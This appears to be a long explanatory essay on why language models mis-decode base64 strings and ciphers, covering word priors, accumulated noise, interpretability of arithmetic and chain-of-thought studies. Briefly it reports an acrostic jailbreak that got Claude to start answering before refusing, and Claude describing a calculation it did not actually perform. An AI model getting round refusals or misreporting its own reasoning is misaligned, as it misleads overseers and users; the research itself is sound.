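Some copying errors have nothing to do with likely words. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to copy long, repetitive strings exactly. In one experiment, the researchers repeated a short block until the string had 1,000 tokens, then changed some tokens at random. The models did worse when more of the blocks remained identical. The researchers argue that a model finds its place in the input by matching nearby text, and that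 repeated text matches in several places.

Base64 can contain the same kind of repetition. Three spaces become ICAg, so heavily indented code produces ICAgICAgICAg. A model that loses its place in these repeated blocks may drop or repeat part of the message, and a tester who looked only at the wrong words might attribute the error to the prior. Short strings without repeated blocks make losing its place less likely.

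Random slips can occur in unrepetitive text too. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly but made mistakes in randomised Lorem Ipsum, a Latin-like filler text. The mistakes appeared in several models and followed no obvious pattern. If base64 errors were random in this way, they would be about as frequent in likely phrases as in unlikely ones, and few of the wrong words would be regularised.

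The last cause to exclude is damaged input. Before the test, the tester should decode every string with ordinary code and check that the result matches the intended text. A damaged string may have no correct answer to compare with the model's.

In the damaged-string example from the comment under the *Base64Bench* post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "CANDIDATE" where, according to the commenter, the first word should have been "CTENIDAE", a family of spiders. The string had lost a character near the start, so strict decoding produces invalid text there. Restoring the missing Q gives "CTENIDADE", which is neither the commenter's word nor the model's. The model had to guess, and a likely word was a sensible guess. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would replace a rare word with a common one when decoding an intact string.

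### Looking at the token probabilities

With some models, the tester can see token probabilities. These are more informative than the answer alone, because two models can both write "own" while one gives "owl" a probability of 45% and the other almost none. The tester compares the probabilities of the two words just after "on my", where the answers diverge. If either word takes several tokens, the tester multiplies the probabilities of its tokens.

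A pair of strings makes it possible to estimate the prior and the evidence separately. Let A be the odds of "own" against "owl" when the string encodes "own", and let B be the same odds when it encodes "owl". If the model is equally good at recognising both strings, then:

prior odds for "own" = √(A × B)

strength of the evidence = √(A / B)

With the invented figures from the earlier calculation, the prior favours "own" by 10,000 to 1 and the evidence has a strength of 6,237 to 1. When the string encodes "own", the prior and the evidence both favour "own", so A is about 62 million. When it encodes "owl", the evidence favours "owl" while the prior still favours "own", so B is about 1.6. The formulas recover the original 10,000 and 6,237 from A and B. In a real test, a large A with a B above 1 would mean that the model responds to the string but not strongly enough. If A and B were nearly equal,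 the string would have almost no effect on the choice of word.

A service that lists only the most probable tokens won't show a word with a probability of one in 62 million. The tester then needs a model that can score a complete answer supplied by the user, or one with public weights. A rougher method is to sample repeatedly at temperature 1. Greedy decoding won't work for this because it picks the most probable token every time. If "owl" has a probability of 38%, it should appear in about 38 of 100 sampled answers, with a standard error of about 5.

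*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to models that transcribe printed Greek. It calculates the probability of each token with and without the page image. If a wrong word is almost as probable without the image, it probably comes from the model's expectations about language. If the image makes the wrong word much more probable, something on the page has contributed to the error.

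In olmOCR-2-7B, errors that replaced a word with another real word depended less on the image than simple confusions between letters did, but in Qwen3-VL-8B these word errors depended on it more. So a fluent wrong word is not enough to show that a model ignored its input. The same comparison would work for base64, with the encoded string in place of the image.

### Silent correction in copying and transcription

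Copying and transcription offer a simpler test of the prior, because the correct text is in plain view and the model doesn't have to convert it. One example is the "resisting correction" task in *Inverse Scaling*, by McKenzie and colleagues. McCoy and colleagues note that models often fixed a typing error in the sentence they had to repeat. In the rot-13 experiment, by contrast, the odd word was correctly spelled and the sentence could have been intended, so changing "otters" to "others" can't count as helpful proofreading.

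Transcription instructions can be ambiguous. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tested 15 systems on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters altered and all of them clearly legible. The general-purpose models were told to extract all the text, but not whether to preserve spelling errors. A base64 test should avoid this ambiguity by asking for the exact text, including any odd words.

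The study's scoring is a good model for base64 because it separates restored words from near misses and from answers that are simply wrong. Of olmOCR-2-7B's mistakes on scrambled English words, 59% restored the original word, which suggests that the prior causes many of the errors. But the model made mistakes on only 4.8% of the scrambled words, so a user would see it restore roughly 3% of them.

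A more focused experiment used one highlighted word from each of 500 English pages. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, restored 4.9% of the words with scrambled letters and 6.0% of those with similar-looking letters substituted. It restored none of the words when random letters replaced them entirely, as one would expect if the model substitutes a likely word only when the input resembles it. The model restored up to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more.

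Most of the plainly wrong answers in that experiment were other prominent words from the same page. They were real words that fitted the topic, but not corrections of the highlighted word. For the same reason, a base64 test would need a separate label for words taken from elsewhere in the prompt.

Older text-recognition programs are a useful comparison because they depend much less on expectations about language. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five vision-language models with two such programs on altered Greek and Arabic text. In Greek, the alterations raised the median share of wrong characters by 13 to 42 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for the older programs. In Arabic, the increases were 11 to 26 points and 3 to 6 points. The researchers say this fits with the models repairing text, but the models could also just be worse at reading unfamiliar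 letter sequences. The overall error rate can't distinguish between these explanations, which is another reason to count regularised answers.

Models also silently correct text that no one has deliberately altered. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examined transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents and found that some vision-language models corrected spelling, punctuation or capital letters without saying so. They corrected some misspellings but not others, so a reader who finds one original misspelling in a transcription can't assume that the model preserved the rest. Where the text was unclear, a system called Surya often chose English words, although the documents were in Spanish. Those words are easy to notice, but finding a corrected Spanish spelling requires comparing the transcription with the original page.

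## Stating an algorithm and carrying it out

The base64 string b24gbXkgb3ds decodes to "on my owl". A model that answers "on my own" may still explain base64 without a mistake. Many web tutorials describe base64 in similar words, so a model can write the explanation by continuing familiar text. But this string probably never appeared next to its decoding in the training data, so to decode it correctly, the network has to work out the six-bit values, or do something equivalent, in the calculation that produces each token.

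Pretraining does not link the two abilities. Learning to predict the text of tutorials makes the model better at writing them, and learning to predict decoded base64 strings makes it better at decoding. The penalty for a wrong prediction doesn't depend on whether the network decodes strings the way its explanation describes.

Addition shows the difference clearly, because researchers have partly traced how a model does it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It ran several calculations in parallel, including one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that found its exact last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating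 people's explanations but had to develop its own way of calculating them.

Claude's answer was right, so a mismatch between explanation and calculation does not always cause an error. However, the mismatch makes a correct explanation poor evidence of how the model calculates. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to find the cosine of a large number and claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

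### Whether the limit is architectural

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that language models explain and execute procedures through separate pathways, and that their design keeps these pathways apart. In the paper's opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and that 9.11 − 9.9 was 0.21, when the difference is −0.79. It also explained correctly how to compare decimals, and it got the same comparison right when presenting it as a teaching example. The correct answer complicates the theory because it shows that the model could carry out the comparison in at least one context.

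The argument concerns transformers, the type of network behind these models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each position. Zhang makes three claims about them:

1. The network's representation of a token blends all the contexts in which the token appeared. LLaMA2-7B-chat continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal".
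2. Attention can only mix information that is already in the context, so the feed-forward layers have to supply the result of a calculation. Training leads them to store patterns instead of a general method.
3. Next-token prediction treats an explanation and a worked sum as two unrelated pieces of text, so learning one does not guide the other.

To test the third claim, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts"), an equation with its answer, and a sentence stating the same result in words. In LLaMA2-7B-chat's internal representations, the instructions clustered well away from the other two forms, which lay closer to each other.

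This is weak evidence for separate pathways. Instructions and equations use different words and symbols, so a model would probably represent them differently even if it used the same mechanism for both. The equations also included their answers, so the model did not have to calculate anything. To show that the separation causes errors, a researcher would have to change one of the supposed pathways and see what happened to the other.

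A model can write the correct digits of a product without computing it exactly, because it only has to give the right token the highest score, and an approximate calculation can do that. This is another problem for Zhang's claim that the architecture sets the limit, which rests partly on the argument that feed-forward layers of a common type cannot compute a product exactly. Decoding Base64 needs no multiplication. Each decoded byte depends on two characters of the string, so three tables of 4,096 entries, one for each position in a three-byte group, cover every case. A network that stored those tables would then need only a way to keep its place in the string.

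Small transformers can also learn to carry out arithmetic procedures. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) divides the school method of addition into four steps and finds that particular parts of a two-layer network perform each step. The networks were trained on three-digit sums, and including a tiny number of longer sums was enough for them to apply the method to longer numbers. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines sums such as 555555555 + 444444448, where a carry from the last digit has to pass through every other digit. Altering activity inside the trained networks confirmed that they computed such carries.

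Zhang discusses a similar result from another study and replies that a model trained only on arithmetic avoids the mixed meanings that tokens pick up from general text. That may be true, but it would mean the gap between explaining and executing a procedure comes from the training data at least as much as from the architecture. Zhang also restricts the analysis to models without tools or written-out reasoning. The evidence supports such a gap in some models but does not show that transformers must have one.

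### What researchers have found inside models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four older models that solve short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced a component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the right answer.

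The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to simple rules, which they call heuristics. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one operand, such as whether it was even. Each heuristic contributed a little, and together they usually gave the right number the highest score. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%.

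Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. For the wrong ones, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was a little lower. These sums had slightly more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics did not explain the errors. This resembles the earlier calculation for "owl" and "own", in which the evidence favoured the right word but not strongly enough. They did not test whether the wrong numbers the model gave were more probable as text.

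Other researchers have found more orderly processes in closely related models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that information about a sum becomes readable in a regular sequence across the layers of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and argues that the model mostly computes simple sums instead of recalling memorised patterns. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that Llama 3 8B handles the units, tens and hundreds largely independently, and probably works out the carries elsewhere. These results may be compatible with a set of heuristics, since many simple rules can together produce an orderly calculation, but they make it harder to describe the model as merely matching patterns.

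The findings about Claude also seem to apply to other companies' models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds numbers from 0 to 99 and found the same types of internal features that Anthropic's researchers had reported, including separate features for the ones digit and the tens digit of the answer.

Researchers have also observed competing signals inside a model. In one Anthropic example, a user hid a forbidden word in the first letters of a phrase, and Claude pieced the word together and began to answer. Features that favour grammatical, consistent text then pushed it to finish the sentence, and it refused only when it started a new one. The example concerns refusals rather than decoding, but it shows that pressure towards a fluent continuation can temporarily outweigh another signal.

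In other failures, the model loses the information it needs for the right answer. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants to count repeated symbols, such as a row of a's separated by commas. As they lengthened the row, each model counted almost perfectly up to some length and then suddenly became unreliable. The wrong answers were often far from the true count and clustered on round numbers such as 500 and 1,000.

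Dai and Fan examined the internal activity of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, which first made an error at 27 items. While the model counted correctly, they could read the count from this activity with a simple linear formula. That signal became unreliable at the same point as the answers. They also supplied the correct answer format and compared the scores the model gave to possible numbers. Beyond the limit, the right number no longer had a clear advantage and sometimes scored below wrong ones. Adjusting the internal signal directly did not reliably restore correct counts.

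So a model can fail because its support for the right answer is slightly too weak, as in the sums, or almost gone, as in the long counts. A different decoding procedure might recover an answer that narrowly lost, but not once the model has lost the count. The round numbers in the long counts suggest that the model relies on its prior when the evidence disappears, since 500 is more common in ordinary text than 483.

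### Errors from accumulated noise

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a cause of errors that does not depend on how probable the answer is. They study tasks that repeat a simple step many times. When a model adds two long numbers, for example, each step requires only two digits and a carry, so attention should ignore everything else. They suggest that the irrelevant tokens still each have a small effect, and that these effects build up as the input gets longer until they are large enough to make the model output a wrong token.

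This "noise" is a fixed imperfection of the network whose effect varies with the input. Unlike the random draw in sampling, it can cause errors even with greedy decoding.

To turn the idea into a formula, they imagine an ideal network that never makes a mistake on the task. The real network's output differs from the ideal one by an error with q independent components. Across inputs of length c, each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²c². The answer is right as long as the sum of the squared components stays below a threshold, τ². With r defined as qσ²/τ², the accuracy is:

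a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The parameters r and q depend on the model and the prompt. The parameter r measures the noise. The average squared error is rc² times the squared threshold, so mistakes become common as c approaches 1/√r. The parameter q is meant to count the plausible ways of going wrong, such as the incorrect tokens that compete with the right one.

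The formula becomes much simpler when q is 2, because then a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.004, it gives the accuracies in the first row below. The second row shows what would happen if every digit had the same independent chance of error and accuracy at 10 digits were the same:

| | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | 40 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated noise | almost 100% | 92% | 46% | 14% |
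| Independent errors | 96% | 92% | 84% | 71% |

Under the noise formula, accuracy stays near 100% for short inputs and then drops quickly as inputs get longer. A model tested only on short inputs can therefore seem to carry out a procedure reliably at any length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with reasoning switched on. For plain addition, they asked for the sum of two numbers of equal length. The formula matched the accuracy of Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Pro. The researchers suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

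To check, they wrote a prompt that told the models to split the numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, deal with the carries and put the result back together. They avoided the word "addition" so that the models would be less likely to use a method they had already learned. With this prompt, the formula matched all three models. The fitted values for the addition tests were:

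| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | r = 0.0041, q = 1.5 | r = 0.0039, q = 2.3 | r = 0.0011, q = 0.24 (poor fit) |
| Addition by the given steps | r = 0.0017, q = 3.5 | r = 0.0010, q = 3.1 | r = 0.0022, q = 0.56 |
| Binary addition | r = 0.0078, q = 9.5 | r = 0.0045, q = 5.2 | r = 0.0052, q = 8.1 |

When the prompt gave the steps, the length at which errors become common, 1/√r, rose from about 16 digits to 24 for Flash and from 16 to 32 for DeepSeek.

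The values of q are harder to interpret as a number of wrong alternatives. A binary digit has only one wrong alternative, yet q for binary addition lies between 5 and 10, perhaps because the models read several digits as one token. Pro's values below 1 don't correspond to any number of alternatives. The formula also fits about equally well overall if the variance grows in proportion to c instead of c², which gives larger values of q. The data therefore support the shape of the curve better than they support this interpretation of q.

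The prompts for two of the other tasks included a full algorithm. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and the other was finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list. Accuracy still fell with length along the predicted curve, so not knowing the procedure can't explain these errors.

A slide presentation by Raju and Netrapalli gives an example in which a model added 9627541239 and 2928938366 and answered 12556479065. The correct sum is 12556479605, so the model swapped two digits near the end. The prior would not predict this error, because neither number is noticeably more likely than the other as ordinary text.

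Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, found a similar pattern with different tasks and more models: GPT-5, two Gemini 2.5 models, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, all without tools. One task was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of an alphabet, so that DABDC becomes ABCAD when the alphabet ends at D. This is close to a Caesar cipher, but the strings contain no words for the model to guess. The other tasks were adding whole numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics using a short table of rules.

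Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped sharply, usually at somewhere between 10 and 100 symbols. Hou and colleagues describe the drop with another two-parameter formula, where N is the length of the output:

accuracy = exp(−β₀ × αᴺ⁻¹ × N)

The parameter β₀ is the basic error rate per symbol, and α measures how much errors build on each other. If α is 1, the errors are independent. With illustrative values of β₀ = 0.0001 and α = 1.1, accuracy is 95% at 30 symbols, 59% at 50 and less than 1% at 70. With α = 1, accuracy at 70 symbols would still be over 99%.

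The two formulas give different predictions for very long inputs. Under the noise formula with q = 2, doubling a long input eventually divides accuracy by four, while the formula from Hou and colleagues predicts a much steeper fall. Both teams found that assuming independent errors does not fit their results, and both suspect interference in the attention layers. But neither team looked inside the models, so the match between curve and data is indirect evidence of interference.

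### Following steps that the prompt supplies

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested execution separately from knowledge of the procedure by giving the model every step. Each of their 55,000 problems starts with two numbers and defines further values one at a time, for example "S₅ = S₄ / S₂". The model has to work through between 5 and 95 steps and give the last value. In some problems, a step can use only the most recent results, while in others it can use results from up to seven steps back.

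The researchers tested 15 models with public weights, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, using greedy decoding. On average, the first answer was right for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100, so large numbers were not the only cause of the decline.

For the ten models that usually wrote out their steps, the researchers also checked each step against the model's own earlier values. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in the shortest procedures to 28% in the longest. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but tracking mistakes, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as the procedures got longer.

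A response could also look complete when it was wrong. Panda and colleagues compared the number of visible steps in each output with the number the procedure required. Of the outputs with exactly the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step correct. The layout of a worked calculation is easy to predict from the prompt, but the values have to be computed. For seven of the models, 12 to 20% of the problems had a correct final answer despite an error in an earlier step. The later steps may not have used the wrong value, or the model may not have reached its answer through the written steps.

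Among the incorrect results for the longest procedures, 43.1% contained no answer in the required format, a failure unrelated to arithmetic. Measuring only final accuracy would group these results with wrong calculations.

These results don't show whether the errors come from noise or from the prior. Panda and colleagues propose no mechanism, and they did not vary how probable the correct answer was. The average also mixes strong and weak models. If every step had the same independent chance of error, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would imply less than 0.1% at 95, far below the 20% they found. They tested no commercial frontier models, so the percentages may not apply to the best current systems.

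### Telling noise from the prior

The two explanations make different predictions when only the output's probability or only its length changes. The noise formula does not include the output's probability, so accuracy should stay the same if the tester replaces a likely sentence with an unlikely one of the same length. In McCoy and colleagues' rot-13 experiment, accuracy fell from 51% to 13%, which noise alone does not explain. The prior does not explain why accuracy on meaningless letter strings collapses as they get longer.

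The errors should also differ in direction. Noise in its simplest form would turn "own" into "owl" about as often as the reverse, while the prior would more often replace the less likely word with the likelier one.

Real errors are not evenly spread, though, even when no answer is more likely than another as text. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) classified the errors that the model Qwen3-4B made at one digit position when adding ten-digit numbers. The digit was one too high or one too low in 657 cases and off by more in only 48. If the wrong digits had been spread evenly, only about a fifth would have been off by one. A missed or extra carry would produce this pattern without any preference for likely text. A tester who keeps seeing the same wrong answer therefore has to ask whether the procedure itself makes that error easy to make.

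Base64 decoding can test this. In the base64 table, the final s of b24gbXkgb3ds sits between r and t, so a model that slipped by one place would decode the last word as "owk" or "owm". "Own" requires a slip of two places, from s to u. If "own" is much more common than "owk" and "owm" among the wrong answers, a simple slip in the table is an unlikely cause, and the prior is a better explanation. No published results for this comparison turned up.

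Noise and the prior can also act together. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that errors need not be equally likely in every direction, and it is easy to err towards a common word. In the earlier calculation, with 99.9% of characters read correctly, the evidence favours "owl" by 62,937 to 1 and the prior favours "own" by 10,000 to 1. On the logarithmic scale of the model's scores, the evidence puts "owl" ahead by 11.0, and the prior reduces that lead by 9.2, to 1.8.

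Suppose that noise shifts the difference between the two scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure). When the two words are equally likely in context, the lead is 11.0, and noise would overturn it less than once in ten million strings. Noise would overturn the lead of 1.8 in about 18% of strings. When the string encodes "own", the prior and the evidence both favor that word and the lead is over 20, so the same noise would almost never cause an error.

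## Having the model write out the steps

Instead of leaving the whole conversion to the network's internal calculation, a user can ask the model to write down the intermediate results first. Researchers call such steps a chain of thought. For b3ds, the last group in the string for "on my owl", they look like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Characters to numbers | b = 27, 3 = 55, d = 29, s = 44 |
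| Numbers to six-bit groups | 011011 110111 011101 101100 |
| Six-bit groups to bytes | 01101111 01110111 01101100 |
| Bytes to letters | o, w, l |
| Letters to word | owl |

In each short step, the model looks something up in a table or splits up digits that are already in the context. After "s =", the candidates are numbers, and the fact that "own" is a common word gives 46 little advantage over 44. When the model writes the word, the letters o, w and l are also in the context, so it only has to copy them.

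The prior still affects the answer at that point. In the earlier calculation, a prior of 10,000 to 1 for "own" left "owl" with only a 38% probability. Suppose the same model copies a plain letter correctly 99.99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 25 letters. The written l then favours "owl" by about 250,000 to 1, raising its probability to 96%. With 99.999% reliability, it would be 99.6%. These figures are invented, but the improvement is general because copying a letter is easier than decoding one, so the prior has to outweigh much stronger evidence.

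An error can also enter earlier. If the model writes 46 for s but does everything else correctly, it still ends with "own", because 46 leads to the code for n. The prior may also affect a letter inside the chain, since n is the more likely letter after "on my ow". Noise remains a problem for long messages because they need many steps. The four characters of b3ds need 14 intermediate results, and the full string needs 42. If each is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 42 are right in about 96% of attempts. However, a reader can check written steps. If the letters are o, w, l and the answer is "own", the model made the mistake when it joined them.

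### Shift ciphers with and without steps

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much writing out the steps helps with shift ciphers, the family that includes rot-13. Every answer was a seven-letter string of two tokens, so that tokenization would not explain the differences in results. The researchers used GPT-2 to score each string's probability and sorted the strings into five groups, from common words such as "mariner" and "paywall" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They then had GPT-4 decipher 100 strings from each group at each of the 25 possible shifts, using greedy decoding.

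For most shifts, GPT-4 decoded no messages correctly when it answered directly. Its average accuracy was 32% when the prompt contained one worked example and instructions to write out the message letter by letter. Accuracy was higher still with instructions to turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift and turn the result back into a letter.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same task with lists of numbers in place of letters. It was nearly perfect, and most of the remaining failures were unfinished answers, so it could do the arithmetic the cipher requires. The prior may explain why it did worse with letters, since a list of numbers doesn't spell a familiar word. But the number version also removed the work of finding letters in the alphabet, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

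Even with written steps, accuracy depended on how probable the answer was. At rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the likeliest strings and 26% of the least likely. At rot-4, the figures were 53% and 8%. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in the chain with the final word, and their counts, out of 100 strings in each row, locate the problem:

| | Letters and word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Letters and word wrong |
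|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

GPT-4 wrote all the letters correctly about as often for unlikely strings as for likely ones (21 times versus 26 at rot-4, and 16 times each at rot-13). Nearly all of the difference in accuracy therefore arose when it joined the letters. At rot-4, it wrote a different word in 14 of the 21 cases where it had the right letters for an unlikely string. The paper illustrates this error with a model that writes S, T, A, Z and then answers "STAY".

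The same habit also corrected many answers. If the message is "STAY" and the model has mistakenly written Z for the last letter, its preference for likely words helps it still answer "STAY". Ignoring the final word and joining the letters by hand is better only when the model writes the letters reliably. With GPT-4, doing this would have raised accuracy on the unlikely rot-4 strings from 8% to 21%, but lowered it on the likely ones from 53% to 26%.

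Some wrong letters had nothing to do with likely words. To undo a shift of 20, a model can move 20 places back or 6 places forward, and GPT-4 sometimes moved 6 places back. Its accuracy was unusually high at rot-13, although that shift takes the most counting when a model uses the shorter direction. Rot-13 is the most common shift on the web, so the researchers attribute the peak to memorisation. They suggest that GPT-4 could reach the answer from memory as well as through the steps, which would explain why it recovered from wrong letters more often at rot-13 than at rot-4. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar overall trends.

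To test whether the letters have to appear in the text, Prabhakar and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place. Accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps. Many of the answers were words such as "encryption" and "Javascript", which are likely in a conversation about codes but unrelated to the message. Telling a model to think silently therefore doesn't replace having it write "o, w, l", at least for a model without special training.

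Mistakes in the worked example, by contrast, did little harm. GPT-4 scored about as well when the example contained random letters, or when it described rot-13 but demonstrated rot-14. The model seems to have copied the layout from the example and relied on its training for the alphabet. This suggests that a base64 prompt should include a place for every intermediate result.

### OpenAI's o1

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought even when the user doesn't ask for one. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, an early reasoning model, to do this. OpenAI hid the chain from users but reported its length in tokens.

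In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the September 2024 preview of o1 on some of the tasks from their earlier experiments. On the shift cipher, o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely, while GPT-4 without written steps had decoded 51% and 13%. o1 was far more accurate, but the gap between its results on likely and unlikely sentences was no smaller than GPT-4's (45 percentage points compared with 38).

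In all four tasks that compared likely with unlikely answers, o1 also tended to use more tokens for the unlikely ones. It used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than to form them the usual way, although its scores on the two tasks were 99.9% and 100%. Counting tokens can therefore reveal a difference in difficulty even when a model makes almost no mistakes, so it is useful for testing newer models.

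o1 did about equally well on rot-13 and the rarer rot-12 when the answer was one of the most likely sentences, but it did worse on rot-12 when the answer was less likely and so harder to guess. It used far more tokens on rot-12 even where its accuracy was nearly identical.

McCoy and colleagues propose two possible causes for the remaining effect. One is that o1 still generates text token by token, which favors likely words in the hidden chain as it does in an answer. The other is that o1 may generate several chains and select those that lead to a plausible-looking result. In the base64 example, it might decode "on my owl" correctly, then change it to "on my own" because that phrase is more plausible. Voting over several answers could introduce the same bias. Because OpenAI hid the chains, the researchers couldn't test either explanation.

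### Cipher tests since o1

The scores for GPT-4 and o1 are out of date because current models are much stronger. No known test repeats the comparison of likely and unlikely answers with a reasoning model from 2026, so the size of the effect today is unknown. The later cipher studies give only indirect evidence.

Musawi and Lu's tests of GPT-4o, with results from December 2024, confirm that written steps help but don't remove the advantage of familiar words. Across encoding and decoding combined, GPT-4o got 11% of English texts right at a shift of 6 when it could give only the result, and 40% when it could answer freely. At a shift of 9, it got 4% and 34% right. It wrote out the letter replacements only when decoding, and the large gap between English and nonsense described earlier comes from those answers. In some of its answers, the final text was wrong even though every replacement was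 right.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models in early 2025, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on nine ciphers. They told the models to think step by step and gave them three solved examples from which to infer the rule. Models often wrote synonyms of the correct words. A letter-by-letter slip would almost never produce a synonym, so the models had probably decoded part of the text and guessed the rest from its meaning.

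To make guessing harder, the researchers took the 40 most predictable texts and added noise before encrypting them. "Card Number", for example, became "Card Numbr", and a number ending in 7654 now ended in "765four". Accuracy fell sharply:

| Model | Original text | Text with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.2% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.5% | 10.4% |
| o1-mini | 24.3% | 5.8% |

The direction of the result fits the prior, but the noise changed the texts' length and format as well as their predictability. Not every failure was a plausible-continuation error, because the models didn't always know the procedure. When the prompt explained the cipher, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by about 32 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by about 5.

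*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in GPT-5, which had to predict the outcome of small programs that compare two numbers. Some programs had a conventional form, and others ran against normal expectations. GPT-5 used more tokens on the unconventional programs but was still less accurate, and raising the token limit didn't fix the errors. The paper attributes the difference to priors from training. However, the test varied how odd the input looked, not how likely the correct answer was.

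Models may also have a prior for the procedure itself. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure this prior, using small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. A model is given a random string and must name the shift that produced it. Every shift is equally plausible for random letters, so a consistent preference for one must come from the model. Such a preference could explain why a model sometimes applies a common shift when the prompt specifies a rare one.

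### Returning to the familiar problem

Altered puzzles provide evidence about more recent models. A researcher takes a well-known problem, changes a detail so that the answer changes, and counts how often a model solves the altered version. A model that gives the original answer is making the same kind of mistake as one that writes "own" for "owl", but it substitutes a whole solution instead of a single word.

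*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle resembles the rabbit-breeding problem that leads to the Fibonacci sequence, except that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual sequence. Another prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and a model treated this as a typo.

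Several of the models could run with extended thinking on or off. Their accuracy on the altered puzzles was:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Three of the four models did much worse with thinking on. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning either way, so this shows that a longer chain can be worse than a shorter one, not that the models would have done better without written steps. Misreading doesn't explain the drop. According to another model that judged the chains, Qwen3-235B identified the altered conditions 97% of the time with thinking on and 86% with it off. It usually identified the altered condition, but its later reasoning returned to the familiar problem.

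Jang and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen3-32B, using altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Without either remedy, its accuracy was 30%. Reminders such as "the problem contains no typing errors" raised this to 36–43%, depending on the wording. Cutting off the thinking after 2,000 tokens raised it to 51%, but reduced accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. For base64, a user could add a reminder that the message may contain unusual words, which the model should not correct. The reminder is easy to add, but these results suggest that it would help only some of the time.

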